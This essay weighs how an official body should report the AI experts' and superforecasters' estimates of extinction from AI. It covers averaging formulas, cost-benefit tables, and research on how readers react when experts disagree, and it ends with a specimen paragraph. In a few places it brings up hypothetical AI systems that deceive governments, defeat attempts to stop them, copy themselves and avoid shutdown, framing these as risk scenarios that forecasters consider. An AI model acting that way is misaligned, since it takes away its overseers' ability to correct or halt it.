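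Existing estimates of this kind have the same problem. Beard and colleagues describe how Martin Hellman estimated the risk of a nuclear war starting from something like the Cuban missile crisis by multiplying the probabilities of four successive events. Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that his estimate was between 0.02% and 0.5% a year, a 25-fold range. They also report that Toby Ord's 10% estimate for AI comes from a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it arrives.

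Each specialist must also assume that all the earlier steps have happened. A virologist who had ordinary epidemics in mind would give too low an answer to the last question, because it concerns an AI that has already defeated every attempt to stop it. No one has tested superforecasters on how governments respond to a machine that is trying to deceive them, either. A chain also covers only one route to extinction, so the body would have to add estimates for the other routes or accept that its total was too low.

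Even so, it would be useful for officials to see the working. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that policymakers find it hard to rely on a number from a black box, and easier to trust analysts who explain the mechanisms behind a decision. A minister who saw the table could ask why the third estimate was 20% and what would lower it. But the final figure doesn't deserve more trust than the XPT's medians just because it has more steps.

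### Averaging 0.38% and 3%

Pooling combines the groups' answers by formula. The arithmetic mean of 0.38% and 3% is 1.69%. Their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 1.07%. Specialists usually apply the geometric mean to odds instead of probabilities, but for risks this small that also gives 1.07%.

The higher estimate dominates the arithmetic mean. The experts contribute 1.5 percentage points of the 1.69%, and the superforecasters contribute 0.19. If the superforecasters cut their estimate to one in a million, the mean would fall only to 1.5%, so an official who chose this method to respect both groups would largely ignore one of them. The geometric mean has the opposite fault, since the same cut would reduce it from 1.07% to less than 0.02%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* notes that, in general, geometric pooling gives substantial weight to low probabilities, unlike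 arithmetic pooling.

A geometric mean is more sensitive to low probabilities than an arithmetic mean, and whether that is a virtue depends on how carefully forecasters chose them. One sceptic in FRI's 2023 study twice multiplied an estimate by ten with hardly any reasoning. Each change would have more than tripled the geometric mean of that estimate and one other person's. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), the geometric method has done well on ordinary forecasting questions, typically better than the arithmetic one, but nobody can run that comparison on extinction.

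The right formula also depends on why the two groups disagree. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) gives conditions under which geometric pooling of odds is exact, such as when both reports repeat the same evidence. After four months of debate, the XPT's groups shared much of their evidence but interpreted it from different starting assumptions. If they had instead each started from even odds and collected separate evidence, the correct method would be to multiply their odds. That gives about 0.012%, far below either estimate, because it counts each group's low figure as separate evidence against extinction.

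The arithmetic mean is correct if one group is right and the official doesn't know which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of somebody who knows nothing about the subject and hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the overall probability is the average, 5.5%. The mean also suits a cost-benefit calculation, because a policy's expected benefit is the average of its benefits in the two cases. But this method assumes that one of the groups is right, and Karger warns that both may be wrong.

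The combined estimate also depends on how much weight each group gets. Giving the experts 72% of the weight raises the arithmetic mean to 2.27%. Clancy's odds, if they applied to AI, would give the experts 25% of the weight and produce a mean of 1.04%. A regulator with a 1% limit would therefore find it exceeded even if it gave the superforecasters three times as much weight as the experts. Under geometric pooling, the experts would need about 47% of the weight for the estimate to exceed 1%.

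None of these results is either group's median, and possibly no participant believed any of them. An official body that published 1.69% would have to present it as its own judgement, produced by a formula and weights it chose. Pooling the individual forecasts wouldn't avoid this. In the XPT, 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts answered the question, so the median of all 117 would probably be much closer to the superforecasters' figure, simply because FRI recruited more of them.

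### When the choice changes the decision

Whether the choice of estimate matters depends on what the official body has to decide. Suppose the United States is considering a policy that would cut the risk of AI extinction by 1% of its current level, for example from 3% to 2.97%. The country has 340 million people. American agencies value safety measures using the value of a statistical life, roughly $10 million, which they estimate from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death or the extra wages they accept for small increases.

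On the superforecasters' estimate, the policy saves about 12,900 lives on average (340 million × 0.38% × 1%), worth $129 billion. On the experts' estimate, it saves 102,000 lives, worth $1.02 trillion. The pooled estimates fall in between.

| Estimate used | Risk by 2100 | Benefit | Worth $50 billion? | Worth $500 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | $129 billion | Yes | No |
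| Geometric mean | 1.07% | $364 billion | Yes | No |
| Arithmetic mean | 1.69% | $575 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Arithmetic, 72% on experts | 2.27% | $771 billion | Yes | Yes |
| AI experts | 3% | $1.02 trillion | Yes | Yes |

A $50 billion policy passes a cost-benefit test on either group's estimate, so officials could approve it without settling the dispute. A $500 billion policy passes on the experts' estimate but fails on the superforecasters', and whether it passes on an equally weighted average depends on the averaging formula. For the larger policy, officials might do better to decide only whether the risk is above or below 1.47%, the level at which the policy breaks even.

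Among other things, the example leaves out that governments normally value future benefits less than present ones. The online post *how much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth* values the same 1% cut at $10.5 billion to the United States, using the superforecasters' figure, $7 million per life and a discount rate of 3% a year. Its author hadn't checked the calculation, but it is easy to reproduce. With the experts' 3% estimate of the risk, the benefit would be about $83 billion. On those assumptions, even the $50 billion policy is worth its cost only if the experts are right.

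The policy's effectiveness is just as uncertain. If it removed 0.1% of the risk instead of 1%, it would be worth $12.9 billion on the superforecasters' figure or $102 billion on the experts', before discounting, and the two groups would again disagree about the cheaper policy. The policy could also do harm by causing delays. If it held back for a year a medical advance that would have saved 10,000 Americans (an invented number), the loss would be $100 billion, equal to most of the benefit of a 1% reduction on the superforecasters' figure and a tenth of it on the experts'. But the example also understates the benefit, because it ignores foreigners, future generations and every disaster short of extinction.

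Shulman and Thornley make a fuller calculation for nuclear war, pandemics and AI together. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, and propose a decade of measures costing less than $400 billion, from vaccine research to AI safety. They assume these measures would lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the population, the measures would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the benefit is $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after ten years of discounting at 7%. Shulman and Thornley conclude that the American government should spend much more on prevention even if it cares only about people alive today.

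They regard their assumptions as cautious, and add that the risk estimates needn't be accurate so long as the risks exceed some low value. On the superforecasters' estimates, the risk from AI may not. The programme has to cut the risk by about 0.06 percentage points to cover its cost. In 2022 the superforecasters put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01%, even with the threshold set at the death of a tenth of humanity rather than extinction. Eliminating that risk wouldn't be enough. The case for the programme then has to rest on nuclear war and pandemics, which the superforecasters saw as greater near-term dangers and which account for nearly all of its cost anyway.

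Officials can also justify spending on pandemic prevention without settling the dispute. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. At that cost, lowering the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth up to $32 billion a year. Officials can base their estimate of that chance on history, since the world has had roughly one pandemic on that scale per century. They have no equivalent record for AI, although measures against misuse or accidents may pay for themselves by preventing smaller disasters that both groups consider likely.

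The choice of group matters more for large programmes aimed at AI alone. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, models a society that can give up consumption to reduce a single extinction risk about ten years away. He values a life at $10 million and gives no value to future generations. In his main case, spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a whole year's national income would remove a quarter of it. A 1% risk then justifies spending 15.8% of national income every year and a 0.5% risk justifies 8.3%, but a 0.1% risk justifies no spending.

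The XPT's figures for 2100 don't belong in this model, because much of that risk is further away. The 2050 figures fit better. If the danger is 20 years off, Jones finds that a 1% risk warrants spending 10.2% of national income a year. The experts' estimate of 1.1% is close to that risk, while the superforecasters' 0.03% is too low for the model to recommend any spending. However, Jones had to guess how effective the spending would be, and he doesn't distinguish between kinds of spending. His recommendation of zero is an argument against a vast general programme, but a cheap measure aimed at a known weakness could still be worthwhile.

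### Whether 1% and 25% call for the same response

One sceptic in FRI's 2023 study wanted the same policy response to a 1% and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity, and was right about cheap measures. Either probability would justify a government in requiring companies to report serious accidents or paying a team to test new models. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that people who differ tenfold about the risk might all support making AI companies legally liable for harm. If so, he said, researchers should look for such agreements instead of trying to reconcile the forecasts. FRI hadn't asked the XPT's participants about liability, so he could only hope they would agree.

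A higher estimate also changes little once a government is already doing nearly everything it can. In Jones's model, doubling the risk from 1% to 2% raises the best level of spending only from 15.8% to 23.2% of national income, because each extra dollar reduces the risk by less and is harder to give up.

But whether a costly measure is worthwhile does depend on the risk estimate. With the same values as before, removing a hundredth of the sceptic's 1% risk is worth about $204 billion to the United States, and removing a hundredth of the 25% risk is worth $5.1 trillion. A measure that did this for $1 trillion would be worth its cost only on the higher estimate. The estimate also matters for a long halt to AI development, which could deprive sick people of treatments. A government can't ask them to accept that loss just because any risk above 1% is too high. It would also have to say how much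 of the risk the halt would remove and whose estimate it used.

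## Whether reporting both estimates is more honest

An official body that doesn't want to choose between the estimates can report both, as RAND did for nuclear war. Each median at least records what a group of people thought in 2022, unlike a pooled figure such as 1.69%.

Readers who have both medians can combine them with whatever weights they like, but nobody can recover the medians from an average. An average of 1.69% could come from 0.38% and 3%, or from 1.6% and 1.78%, in which case the two groups would nearly agree. Readers with both medians can also change their weights when new evidence arrives, for example when FRI scores the forecasts for 2030.

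Reporting both figures also shows that the two groups still disagreed after four months of argument. Readers who see only one figure may assume that the forecasters converged on it.

### What two medians leave out

About half of the superforecasters gave answers below their median of 0.38%, and about half of the AI experts gave answers above their median of 3%. So at least roughly half of the 117 people who answered were outside the range between the two medians. Readers can easily mistake these medians for the lowest and highest reasonable estimates.

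Answers varied far more within each group than the medians differed between the groups. Excluding answers of zero, the highest superforecaster estimate of extinction risk from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest. At least a tenth of the superforecasters put the risk below 1 in 5 million. Two of the 29 AI experts gave far lower answers than the rest. The other 27 were spread fairly evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from about 0.1% to near certainty.

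A median hides almost all of this variation. The superforecasters' median would be 0.38% whether those below it had answered 0.3% or one in a trillion. If they had answered 0.3%, an official could report that most of the group saw a small but real risk, whereas answers of one in a trillion would mean that half the group thought the subject hardly worth discussing.

Asking about a nearer date doesn't reduce the disagreement. The AI experts' extinction forecasts for 2030 spanned about ten orders of magnitude, a far wider range than most of their answers for 2100. An official body that published only short-range figures, hoping they would be firmer, would hide more disagreement than if it published the 2100 figures.

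Printing the medians in an official report could also give small, selected samples more authority than they deserve. If FRI had recruited six more AI experts who were all very worried, the median would have moved up three places in the ranking. Because the answers varied so widely, that would have roughly doubled the median, to between 6% and 7%. Adding six sceptics instead would have roughly halved it.

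Many people's views lie outside both figures, so a report that prints "the experts' estimate" needs to specify which experts. The highest median of any group in the tournament was 4.75%, from only 15 people who study existential risk in general (Shendruk 2026, *Stop trusting the extinction math*, a newsletter article). At a summit for people who work on such risks, the median of 59 answers for extinction by 2100 was 25%. By contrast, the prominent AI researcher Yann LeCun has put the chance of extinction from AI below that from an asteroid, which implies less than one in a million this century.

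If an official report gave both medians, a minister who opposed regulation could cite 0.38% and one who wanted it could cite 3%, and both could truthfully credit the report. A single official figure wouldn't prevent this selective choice. Officials would make it earlier, when they picked the group or the formula, and outsiders would find it harder to notice. If both medians appear in the same sentence, a journalist can at least see what the minister left out. A government could also turn Karger's advice into a rule by requiring every cost-benefit analysis to show the result with each estimate.

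### How people react when experts disagree

An official body could write that superforecasters put the risk at 0.38% and AI experts at 3%, or that informed opinion puts it between 0.38% and 3%. Psychologists call the first kind of message conflict and the second imprecision or ambiguity, and they have compared how people react to the two.

In the three studies in *Conflict aversion*, Smithson (1999) found that people generally preferred two sources who agreed on a vague message to two who contradicted each other, even when both pairs conveyed equivalent information. They also considered the conflicting sources less credible. He suggests that disagreement makes people suspect the sources and forces them to side against at least one. When the outcome was bad, preferences split almost evenly, but the conflicting sources still lost credibility. Readers of a report on extinction might therefore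 not mind seeing two figures but still find the people who gave them less credible.

Insurance professionals react both when experts agree on a range and when they give conflicting estimates. In *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011) asked 80 people at American insurance companies to set premiums for homes at risk of fire, flood or hurricane. Any damage would cost $100,000 per home, and two modelling firms had estimated its annual probability. In one version, both firms said 1%. In another, both said it was between 0.5% and 2%. In the third, one firm said 0.5% and the other said 2%. This fourfold gap is half the size of the gap between superforecasters and AI experts in the XPT.

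The insurers charged on average 25% more for a one-year contract when the firms agreed on a range than when they agreed on 1%, and 30% more when the firms disagreed. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. Averaging may explain part of both increases, because the midpoint of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, which alone would justify a 25% higher premium. Cabantous and colleagues tried to allow for this, but they gave the expected loss at the midpoint as $1,125 instead of $1,250 (1.25% of $100,000). But the median premiums rose by at least 50%, so averaging probably doesn't explain everything.

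How the insurers judged the firms depended on the hazard. When the firms agreed about fire, 58% of the insurers thought both had done their work very well, but only 20% thought so when the firms disagreed. For floods and hurricanes, disagreement made no significant difference. Insurers have plenty of data on house fires and expect competent modellers to reach the same answer. Nobody has data on extinction, so readers may be as forgiving of forecasters who disagree about it as the insurers were with floods and hurricanes, although the experiment didn't test anything so extreme.

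Cabantous (2007), in *Ambiguity Aversion in the Field of Insurance*, earlier found a clearer dislike of conflict among 78 French actuaries, who charged more when experts disagreed than when the experts' estimates were merely imprecise. The setting may explain some of these differences. In the experiments in *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information*, participants treated conflict and ambiguity alike when choosing between a small certain payment and a larger uncertain one. They strongly avoided conflict only when the alternative was an otherwise identical ambiguous lottery. Readers of an official report see only one version of the paragraph, so their dislike of conflict may be weak.

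It would be false to present 0.38% to 3% as an agreed range, because the XPT's groups did not agree that the risk lay between those figures, and many participants thought it lay outside them. Readers may also turn a range back into an average. Smithson (2015), in *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict*, analysed how people in 24 countries interpreted phrases from climate reports. Each person gave a lowest, a highest and a best estimate of the probability that the writers meant, and about three-quarters of the best estimates were within five percentage points of the midpoint between the other two. Readers shown 0.38% and 3% might likewise settle on the midpoint, 1.69%, even if the official body printed both estimates to avoid giving a pooled figure. This is only a guess for such small numbers, because a five-point margin would cover the whole range.

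A better format would give each group's median and the spread of its answers. Benjamin and Budescu (2018), in *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty*, showed 130 students pairs of forecasts for sea-level rise. When one expert predicted 10 inches and the other 40, the students rated the forecasts worse than when both predicted 10 to 40 inches. In a second study, which used various pairs of ranges, people rated overlapping ranges much like ranges both experts agreed on, and ranges that didn't overlap much like outright conflict. The superforecasters' and AI experts' answers overlapped a great deal, so printing only the medians makes the groups look more divided than they were.

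### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Officials may fear that caveats will make the public trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, with 5,780 people, that tested this. In the first, participants read a figure for British unemployment, India's tiger population or global warming since 1880. Some saw only the figure, some saw it with a numerical range, and some saw it with a statement that it "could be somewhat higher or lower".

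On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 with no stated uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal warning. The small drop for the range was not statistically significant. Trust in the writers of the report hardly changed with the range (4.58 against 4.55) but fell to 4.19 with the warning. The last experiment ran on the BBC News website, where some readers saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. They thought the figure was less certain than other readers did, but trusted it and the statisticians about as much.

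These results favour giving numbers over writing that the risk is "uncertain". But the ranges were narrow and concerned facts about the past or present. No statistician in the studies reported that colleagues' estimates differed by a factor of 100 billion.

Showing the public that experts disagree may do more harm than giving a numerical range. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covers 68 experiments with 38,947 participants. Most of the negative effects on belief and credibility came from showing disagreement, which never had a positive effect. Numerical ranges and probabilities had positive effects or none.

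The contrast looks smaller in a newer analysis, *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025), which combined the results of 43 articles. Disagreement lowered people's attitudes by 0.12 standard deviations, numerical uncertainty lowered them by 0.15, and neither affected credibility. A fall of 0.12 would take a typical reader from the 50th percentile to about the 45th. The two reviews differ partly because Gustafson and Rice mainly recorded whether each effect was significant, while Guo and colleagues measured its average size.

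An official body would probably lose little trust by printing both estimates, and some loss might even be appropriate. If readers trust an extinction estimate of 0.38% or 3% as much as they trust the unemployment rate, the body has misled them.

### The case for publishing no number

An estimate of more than 10% by Anthropic's Evan Hubinger prompted two writers, in September and October 2026, to attack the whole practice of estimating extinction risk. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Weather forecasters have physics and long records, and air safety has more than a hundred years of data, but she argues that people who forecast extinction have nothing to put into their equations. She says combining the XPT's answers turns many baseless numbers into one, and repeating the tournament would only produce newer hunches. She also thinks talk of extinction distracts people from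 harm AI is already doing, such as a fraud in which criminals used fake videos of Canada's prime minister to take nearly $1 million from an 86-year-old woman.

Harford doubts that exchanging p(doom) figures is a good way to begin the serious conversations about regulating AI. He describes strategic planners at a large maker of mainframe computers who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't seriously consider whether customers would want it in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles. Even with a perfect forecast, they wouldn't have known what to build. Similarly, a government that knew the exact probability of extinction still wouldn't know which safeguards to require.

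Both of the XPT's groups easily beat the educated public on short-run questions, so Shendruk goes too far when she writes that experts' guesses are no better than anyone else's. But she is right that a percentage for 2100 suggests more knowledge than anyone has. Her article also shows how easily such figures change meaning when repeated. She restates Hubinger's "within the next decade" as "by 2030", which cuts the period from ten years to about four.

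Harford's example shows that a decision requires more than a probability, but it doesn't show that governments can decide without one. A finance ministry that has to divide money between AI safety and pandemic prevention will assume something about the size of each risk, even if nobody writes it down.

Karger made a similar point in 2024. He told Rodriguez and Harris that congressional hearings and policy workshops already rely on an unstated assumption that the risks are large enough to matter. With what he calls a "reference set of probabilities", someone can say they are more worried than the superforecasters, or less worried than the experts, and explain why.

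He compares this with the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has tracked economists' expectations of inflation and growth since the 1960s. The comparison works for tracking opinion over time but not for accuracy, because economists soon learn what inflation was and can correct their methods. An official body should therefore publish the XPT's medians as a dated record of opinion, not as a measurement of the risk.

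Readers can also misunderstand a report that leaves out numbers. Smithson reports that readers of the climate reports took phrases such as "very likely" to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the writers intended. Adding the numerical range beside the phrase reduced the error but didn't remove it. Readers of the International AI Safety Report could misjudge "implausible" in the same way.

### A specimen paragraph

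An official report could describe the XPT's results like this:

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked two groups how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or reduce the world's population below 5,000, by 2100. Forecasting closed on 31 October, before the release of ChatGPT. The median answer was 0.38% among 88 superforecasters, whom the institute invited because of their accuracy on short-run questions, mostly about politics and economics. It was 3% among 29 AI experts, whom the institute selected from volunteers for their knowledge of AI or its risks. Neither group was a representative sample, and they still disagreed after four months of discussion. Answers also varied widely within each group. At least a tenth of the superforecasters answered less than 1 in 5 million, and the AI experts' answers ran from well below 0.1% to above 50%. In a later survey, 78 of the superforecasters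 and 23 of the AI experts estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 on the assumption that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070. Their medians were 1% and 6%, compared with 0.225% and 2% for AI extinction without that assumption. A separate study in 2023 asked 22 people with opposing views what would change their minds about an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The sceptics' median would rise from about 0.1% to 1% if testers found by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The concerned group's median would fall from 25% to 2% if most people who had studied the problem closely accepted a theoretical solution to making AI pursue the goals people intend. By 2025 superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate on short-run questions, but nobody knows which group forecasts extinction better.

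The closing date comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Readers need it because both groups underestimated AI progress, and their members may have changed their views since 2022.

The definition prevents a mistake that even Karger made when, speaking from memory to Rodriguez and Harris, he gave the tournament's figures for AI extinction as 6% and 1%. Those were its medians for extinction from any cause.

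The sample sizes include only the people who answered this question. An official who instead quoted the tournament's total of 169 participants would make the medians look better supported than they are, particularly the experts' 3%.

The description of how FRI selected each group needs neutral wording, because the wording can affect whom readers believe. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* reports an experiment in which participants rated their trust in a scientist who disputed a claim. Average trust was 5.52 when the scientist had relevant expertise and 3.39 when the expertise was unrelated. A vested interest lowered it from 4.95 to 3.96. Calling the superforecasters "people with no background in AI", or the experts "people whose careers depend on the danger", would push readers towards the other group.

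The spread shows that informed estimates extend beyond the range from 0.38% to 3%. FRI has published the data, so officials could improve on the specimen's rough figures by calculating the range that contains the middle half of each group's answers.

The conditional forecasts show how much each estimate depends on powerful AI arriving at all. The specimen puts them beside the same people's earlier medians to make the comparison fair. Following the survey's wording, it gives no cause for the 1% and 6%.

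Officials can watch for the AI abilities that people said would change their minds, but this is weak evidence because it comes from only 22 people. If testers report those abilities, the official body should ask both groups for new estimates, because the old medians would probably no longer match what either group believes.
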